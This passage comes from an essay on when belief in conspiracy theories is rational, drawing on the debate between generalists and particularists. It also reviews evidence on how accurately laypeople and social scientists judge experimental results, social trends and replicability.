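Keeley adds that large organisations leak. Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year. Ten people would have a 90% chance of keeping it for a year, 100 people a 37% chance, and 500 people less than 1%. Real conspirators don't act independently, because the same fear or loyalty may keep them all silent. Pigden points out that the Nazis' mass murder of millions stayed hidden for a time. Hannah Arendt, a Jewish activist who followed politics closely, first heard of the extermination programme in 1943 and did not think it proven until six months later.

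By contrast, believing in the Watergate cover-up in 1972 meant distrusting the White House, but it required less distrust of everybody else as time passed, because reporters and others kept finding evidence. Keeley's argument therefore counts against people who hold on to a theory while investigations keep failing to support it, but it hardly applies to a theory that is a week old. It does show what is wrong with Frank's reasoning, because if Grace had found nothing, he would have decided that she was in on it.

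Pigden denies that many conspiracy theories require enough lying to cast doubt on testimony in general. He also argues that a rule against believing in conspiracies would itself make much of history unintelligible, because people have to plan coups, assassinations and many other crimes in secret. Under it, historians could accept that there was gunpowder under the English parliament in 1605, but not that Guy Fawkes and his friends put it there. In 1938 Stalin's government tried a group of leading communists for treason. They were either plotting or the victims of a plot to frame them, so the rule would forbid any opinion about their guilt.

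This is a decisive objection to a general ban, but Keeley does not propose one. Dentith (2016), in *Treating Conspiracy Theories Seriously*, lists him among the particularists, who reject any general case against conspiracy theories and judge each one on its own evidence. Generalists think there is something wrong with conspiracy theories as a class.

### Disagreeing with the experts

The philosopher Neil Levy (2007), in *Radically Socialized Knowledge and Conspiracy Theories*, makes an argument that would apply to Frank from the first day. He takes the typical conspiracy theory to be one that conflicts with the account given by the relevant epistemic authorities, meaning the people society recognises as experts on the matter, and argues that it is almost never rational to accept such a theory. Many kinds of knowledge are available only to people who work among others who can inform and correct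 them. Someone who embraces a conspiracy theory, even a true one, risks losing that company, and with it the ability to investigate anything properly, including the theory itself.

Levy's argument fits Frank better than Grace. Grace distrusts the White House, but she still has editors, informants and rival reporters who would be eager to prove her wrong. A person can reject one institution's account and still rely on others.

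The philosopher David Coady accepts that in an ideal society it might almost always be rational to believe official stories, but doubts that such a society has ever existed or will. Coady (2007) also argues that even if we define conspiracy theorists as irrational, the more worrying irrationality is at the opposite extreme, presumably among people who refuse to suspect anyone. Pigden objects that what counts as official varies from place to place. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British government said that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and the Iraqi government denied it. A rule of believing officials would have made the claim reasonable in London and unreasonable in Baghdad, whatever evidence people had. Dentith complains in *Expertise and conspiracy theories* that even philosophers confuse being in authority with being an expert.

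Levy has an answer to Pigden and Dentith. As Mittendorf (2023) notes in *Should We be Generalists about Official Stories?*, Levy distinguishes stories that come from political authorities, whose endorsement is no sign of truth, from those that come from epistemic authorities. The White House was a political authority and also the suspect, so Levy needn't say that anyone should have believed its denials.

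Some generalists now claim only that people should start out sceptical of theories that contradict the authorities and let the evidence change their minds. At the AAP (2026), the annual conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, critics replied that generalism can't really be this weak. Even so, a sceptical starting point makes a considerable difference. If a theory starts with a 2% chance of being true, passing the strict check from the Bayes' rule example raises its chance only to 14%. Passing three independent, equally strict checks would raise it to 91%. Grace would be right to want several sources, and Watergate would still pass. A particularist could accept all of this as long as the 2% came from evidence about similar theories and not from the label "conspiracy theory".

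*Genuine Generalism* (2025) defends a definition of "conspiracy theory" that makes generalism true, because testimony from people better placed to know undermines any theory that fits it. In *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, Noordhof (2025) identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them, and argues that particularists must reject even this claim.

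### When the authorities deserve trust

Levy's argument works only if the authorities' word is good evidence, which society's recognition of them doesn't guarantee. In 2022 he added the condition that people ought to defer to institutions that claim to be authorities if, and only if, the other institutions of civil society accept the claim. Whether that acceptance is good evidence depends on how those institutions reach it. Their agreement is strong evidence if newspapers, universities and professional bodies look into the matter separately, but it adds little to a press release that they all repeat.

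Hayward (2023), in *The Applied Epistemology of Official Stories*, argues that official stories would be most reliable in a society where no special interest can dominate institutions, government is open and subject to checks, the press is free, and every section of society can take part on fair terms. He doubts that actual societies come close enough to this. He describes one respected organisation that he thinks gave in to political pressure and blocked its own scientists from testifying, though he warns against generalising from a single case.

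Hayward recommends trusting authorities by default, as anti-reductionists do with other speakers, but suspending that trust when a significant part of the public seriously contests a story. This seems to give public disagreement too much weight, since large groups have contested evolution and human-caused climate change for decades without giving anyone a good reason to doubt either. The authorities' own behaviour is a better guide. Brooks (2023), in *On the Origin of Conspiracy Theories*, argues that citizens of open democracies are justified in presuming that journalists, academics and scientists are pursuing the truth in good faith, and that this presumption creates expectations about how they will behave. Experts who destroy records or punish colleagues for asking questions fail to meet those expectations and give people a reason for doubt.

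By Dretske's standard, we can learn something from others if they wouldn't say it unless it were true. We can therefore test an authority by asking whether it would have reported a conspiracy if there had been one. In 1972 the White House would not have, but an investigator who could demand documents and whose career did not depend on the President probably would have. The authority must also have looked into the matter, because silence from experts who never investigated is no evidence that there was nothing to find.

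If an authority passes this test, Levy is right about most people. An amateur who rejects its findings because of a few odd facts is probably making a mistake, and even if the amateur's theory later proves true, they won't have known that it was. The exceptions are people like Grace, who have evidence that the authority lacks or has ignored.

People can imitate even a trustworthy authority. *Contrarianism conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) points out that someone can fabricate the appearance of an official source and mislead experts as well as the public, and concludes that official explanations also need judging case by case. If a forger put a council's crest on an invented report blaming rents for the empty classrooms, residents who believed it would be right, but lucky in the same way as Ben, even if the real council were honest.

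## How accurate people are about society without research

Testing whether untrained judgement about society is reliable means counting how often it is right, which requires an independent record of the right answers. Nobody keeps such a record for the causes of events like a school's decline, so researchers have mostly tested people on the results of experiments, or on whether something measurable, such as the crime rate, would go up or down.

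A score also has to be compared with a baseline. Someone who guesses the direction of 60% of trends correctly has done badly if 80% of them rise, because always answering "up" would have scored 80%.

### Guessing the results of experiments

The Yale psychologists Anton Gollwitzer and John Bargh asked people without training in psychology about general human tendencies that social psychologists have studied, such as whether people work harder in groups or alone and whether hitting a stuffed doll makes an angry person feel better. According to Neuroscience News, research has found that people on average work harder alone and that hitting the doll doesn't help. In six studies with 1,143 participants, published in 2018, some people reliably answered better than others. They tended to be more intelligent, more curious about complex problems, more introverted and lonelier. They were also less inclined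 to put someone's behaviour down to character when the situation had caused it.

Untrained people differ quite a lot in how well they judge social questions, but someone can be better at it than most of their neighbours and still often be wrong. The answer key also consisted of published findings, some of which may be false.

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, avoided this problem by using 27 well-known findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate by repeating the original studies. They gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology a short description of each finding and asked whether it had held up. The participants were right 59% of the time. Since 14 of the 27 findings had held up, someone who always answered yes would have scored 52%. When the researchers also told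 participants how strong the original evidence was, the score rose to 67%.

A score of 59% is better than guessing, but one such opinion is weak evidence. If people with this score recognise true and false claims equally well, one person's judgment that a claim is true raises its chance of being true from 25% to about 32%. The weak check in the earlier example of Bayes' rule had roughly the same effect.

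The participants judged the findings much more accurately when most of them agreed. Nine of the ten findings they trusted most had replicated, compared with five of the 13 that divided them and none of the four they trusted least. The one trusted finding that failed to replicate, as Hoogeveen and colleagues describe it, was that people feel worse about their lives after comparing themselves with someone everybody respects and likes. So many people may have believed it because it is easy to imagine feeling that way.

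In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) compared how well experts and other people could forecast the results of an experiment. The experiment tested 15 ways of motivating people to put effort into a task, some with pay and others without. The forecasters were 208 academic experts, along with PhD students, undergraduates, business students and people recruited online. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results, and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

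An average can do this because individual errors partly cancel out. If the right answer is 24 and three people guess 10, 20 and 36, they are wrong by 14, 4 and 12, but their average is 22, which is wrong by only 2. Averaging doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake. If all three people guess 15 too high, their average is also 15 too high.

As a group, the experts made smaller errors than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the 15 arrangements by effectiveness. An expert's academic rank, field and number of citations were unrelated to accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope also identified some non-expert "superforecasters", who did better than the experts on forecasts not used to select them.

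*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reanalyses five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments, and compares their predictions with crude rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect". The scientists were never consistently better than the rules and were often worse. Their predictions varied a lot, and they tended to overestimate how well interventions work.

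This can be consistent with DellaVigna and Pope's results, because forecasters can be good at ranking effects and bad at estimating their size. Suppose three interventions have real effects of 1, 2 and 3, and a scientist predicts 5, 6 and 7. The scientist has ranked them correctly, but a prediction of no effect would have been closer for all three.

The largest collection of such forecasts shows the same combination. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website for collecting forecasts of their studies. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but effects tended to be larger where the average forecast was higher. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's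 field made no difference.

People may do worse when choosing between remedies that all sound sensible. In *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, participants predicted which of several measures would make people discriminate less by looks. Only two worked: making a specific plan for how to respond, and introducing a delay. In each of three studies, fewer than 1% of participants picked exactly those two, and more than 2% thought those two would be the only ones to fail. Participants did better than chance on planning and correctly predicted that rewards wouldn't help. They did worse than chance on the delay and on two ineffective measures, including asking people to commit to being objective.

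These tests come closer to testing explanation than the others in this section. Someone who predicts an experiment's result says what would happen if one factor were changed, and on Woodward's account an explanation has to get that right. But an experiment shows what a factor does under the experiment's conditions, not which factor caused an event in a particular town.

### Forecasting changes in society

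The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the article on psychological elitism, did the best-known work on expert forecasts. He collected political experts' forecasts over about two decades and published his findings in 2005. The experts were rarely more accurate than simple statistical models. Tetlock asked mostly about particular political events, and later researchers have also asked about gradual changes in a whole society.

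*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) describes two forecasting tournaments held during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams of social scientists received monthly American figures from January 2017 onwards on 12 subjects, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and bias about race and about women's careers. In the spring of 2020, 86 teams forecast the next 12 months for whichever subjects they chose. In the autumn, 120 teams, some of them new, forecast the last six of those months using more recent figures.

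The researchers compared the forecasts with three statistical methods that ignore causes. One used the average of past figures, another added random steps like those in the past, and the third extended a straight line. In the spring tournament, the scientists were significantly better than all three on one of 12 subjects, people's stated beliefs about gender and careers. In the autumn they were better on five, all about racial or gender bias. But their forecasts of polarisation had about twice the error of the straight line.

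The researchers also showed the figures to 802 members of the American public in the spring and asked for their forecasts. Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public. They did better on four subjects, but the evidence for a difference was strong only for life satisfaction.

About half the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and the others used the past figures in a model. In the spring tournament, only the teams with a model did better than the public. Simple models did better than complicated ones. Having published research on the subject helped a little, and so did experience of earlier forecasting competitions.

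This is a poor record for theory without data, but it doesn't measure how well people do with no information. The members of the public had seen more than three years of figures, which few people have when they explain what is happening to society. The period was also exceptionally hard to forecast. When the scientists made new forecasts in the autumn for the same six months, with figures from the start of the pandemic, their errors fell by about a fifth.

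Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, asked an easier question, whether things would go up or down. In April and May 2020 they surveyed 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, and 394 members of the American public, and later checked the answers against national data. On average, the scientists' six-month predictions were right about the direction of change 50.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The public did about equally well. The scientists' 12-month predictions, which covered fewer subjects, were right only 35.1% of the time.

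The table shows the share of scientists who were right about each subject. A dash means the researchers had no suitable national data for that date.

| Subject | Right about the change after six months | Right about the change after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarisation | 73% | – |
| Trust in other people | 61% | – |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
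| Traditional values | 50% | – |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | – |
| Individualism | 35% | – |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | – |
| Birth rate | – | 54% |

The scientists largely agreed with one another about depression, loneliness and life satisfaction, so the overall figure of 50.5% does not mean that everyone was guessing. They were right about depression for the first six months but wrong about loneliness and life satisfaction. Averaging their answers would not have corrected these mistakes, because most of the scientists had made the same ones.

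The scientists might simply have been unable to foresee how the pandemic would go. To check this, the researchers asked another 270 scientists and 411 members of the public in the autumn what had changed since April. These scientists were right 51.9% of the time, slightly better than the forecasts, and their errors were mostly on the same subjects. For example, most thought that Americans' life satisfaction had fallen when it hadn't, so anyone who tried to explain the fall would have been explaining something that had not happened. Few of the national figures were public then, so the scientists had to rely on much the same impressions as everyone else.

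In the autumn survey, people who relied on vivid personal experiences were right about the direction of change more often, and people who relied on news reports were right less often. This is mildly encouraging for Carla and less so for Ben, but it is only a correlation, and the questions were about the whole country.

The results also bear on how far to trust experts quoted in the news. Hutcherson and colleagues found 719 statements about the pandemic's effects that 213 psychological scientists had made in news articles between March and May 2020. Almost half came with no justification, and only about a fifth of the justifications referred to research. A quarter of the statements were outside the scientist's own area. Yet when the researchers asked 203 Americans who would be most accurate about such matters, the respondents ranked psychologists near the top. People have different grounds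 for trusting a psychologist's published research than for trusting a remark the same psychologist made to a reporter.

Confidence isn't a dependable sign of accuracy either. In the tournaments, the experts' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that confident forecasters were less accurate. In the pandemic survey, confident people were more often right about the direction of a change but exaggerated its size. Ann's certainty about the landlords therefore gives her neighbours little reason to believe her.

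### How often published findings hold up

If untrained judgement should be assessed on its record, social science should be too. The best current evidence comes from SCORE, a research programme that published its results in April 2026. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026), 865 researchers analysed nearly 3,900 articles from fields including criminology, economics and education.

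*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the SCORE team's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. In each case, the original researchers had claimed to find an effect. The replications were large enough that nearly all of these effects should have appeared again if they were real and as big as reported. Only 151 of the 274 did, or 55.1%. Counted by paper, the rate was 49.3%.

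These rates depend on how the team judged success, and the 13 ways it tried gave rates between 28.6% and 74.8%. For the main figure, a replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The New York Times (2026) reports that an earlier project in the 2010s matched the original results of 100 psychology papers only 39% of the time. The two projects sampled different fields and years, so the difference doesn't show that research has improved.

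The 55% measures something different from the 59% that untrained people scored in Hoogeveen's study, so comparing them doesn't show that science is no better than common sense. A coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, but only about 2.5% of claims made up at random would pass a test at the usual level of significance by chance in the claimed direction.

This makes it possible to estimate how many of the original claims were true. Let t be the share of true claims, and suppose that a replication detects 99.6% of true effects, the median figure for the SCORE replications. Then

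0.996t + 0.025(1 − t) = 0.551

which gives t = 0.54, so a little over half the claims were true. Since published effects are often exaggerated, the replications probably missed more of the real ones than this. If they detected only 80% of true effects, t would be 0.68.

On either assumption, a claim that passed its replication has about a 98% chance of being true, by Bayes' rule. A single published finding in social science is therefore fairly weak support for an explanation, and a replicated one is much stronger. Dev's comparison of districts is more like the single finding until somebody repeats it. But the calculation assumes that only chance could make a false claim pass, and it doesn't test causes. The link between rents and shrinking schools would replicate even if developers were the real cause.

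Nobody has taken a fair sample of the explanations people give without research and checked them, so there is no comparable figure for their accuracy. Researchers have published social science's unimpressive record and are trying to improve it, but most everyday explanations have no record to compare it with.

### Laboratory errors and everyday mistakes

People may judge better in daily life than their poor test scores suggest. In *Errors and Mistakes*, the American psychologist David Funder (1987) distinguishes an error, a laboratory judgement that departs from a model of how people ought to judge, from a mistake, a false judgement about the real world. He compares errors to optical illusions, such as the one in which two equal lines lie between rails that converge towards a horizon and the upper line looks longer. In a real landscape, the more distant of two objects that take up the same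 space in the eye usually is larger. Psychologists who study vision treat the illusion as a clue to how people see accurately.

Funder thinks that psychologists who study social judgement should do the same. In an experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, participants read essays in favour of Fidel Castro and learned that the writers had had no choice about which side to take. Many still thought that the writers supported Castro. Psychologists took this as evidence that people blame character too much and circumstances too little. Funder points out that the experimenter handed people an essay and asked what its writer believed. In ordinary conversation, people don't offer information unless they think it is relevant, so participants could reasonably assume that the essay would help them answer. When the psychologist George Quattrone ran a similar experiment but asked about pressures on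 the writer, participants exaggerated those instead.

This is a good reason not to conclude from a laboratory result that people misunderstand their friends. It applies to some of the tests here, since people don't normally have to guess from a paragraph whether a stranger's experiment will replicate. It applies less to the pandemic surveys, which concerned actual changes in a country, so wrong answers were mistakes about the real world. Even so, few people need to know in daily life whether loneliness is rising nationally, and someone who is bad at judging that may still be good at noticing which of their neighbours are lonely.

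Funder argues only that errors in the laboratory can't settle whether everyday judgements are accurate. He wants researchers to have people judge real individuals in realistic settings, then check whether the judges agree with one another and can predict how those individuals will behave. For judgements about society as a whole, agreement is the weaker check, since most of the scientists in 2020 agreed about life satisfaction and were wrong. Prediction also has a weakness.

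### Why a good forecast may rest on a bad explanation

Watts accepted that a successful prediction doesn't prove a cause. In the tournaments, a straight line through past figures often forecast social change as well as the scientists did, without explaining any of it.

Suppose Ann says that a school will lose more pupils next year because landlords are greedy, and it does. Someone who blamed falling births would have made the same forecast, as would someone who had only noticed that pupil numbers had been falling for five years. The result supports all three forecasts equally, so it can't show what caused the loss. The evidence would favour Ann's explanation only if she had correctly forecast something the others would not have, such as a larger loss in the streets where rents had gone up most.

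People can also explain social change well even when they forecast it badly. Grossmann and colleagues speculate that the killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the movement that followed changed American attitudes to race. In April 2020, a social scientist who understood those attitudes thoroughly could not have foreseen the killing, but might have explained its effects correctly afterwards. Grossmann and colleagues also point out that many social scientists build theories about individuals and small groups, which may be sound and still not add up to a forecast for a whole country.

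For this reason, a score of about 50% for forecasts doesn't mean that half of people's explanations are false. Grossmann and colleagues note that asking people to "predict" events that have already happened is closer to a test of their explanations, since they know what else was going on at the time. The autumn 2020 survey came nearest to this, but it asked what had changed, not why.

How accurate people are also depends on the subject. In the tournaments, everyone forecast stable things more accurately than volatile ones, and in the pandemic survey the share of scientists who were right about the same six months ranged from 13% to 89%, depending on the subject. Anyone using these figures to judge a resident of the school's town has to decide which one applies, which is the generality problem again. Ella, who only imagined the families' situation, is perhaps closest to the scientists who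 relied on intuition, but she was explaining the behaviour of people much like herself, while they were forecasting a national average in a pandemic.

Carla asked most of the people who had made the decision why they had made it. None of the studies fits her case, because she didn't predict anything or estimate a trend from general impressions. To measure how reliable her method is, researchers would have to collect the reasons that departing families give to school secretaries in many towns and compare them with independent evidence, such as rent records and what similar families did when their rents stayed the same.
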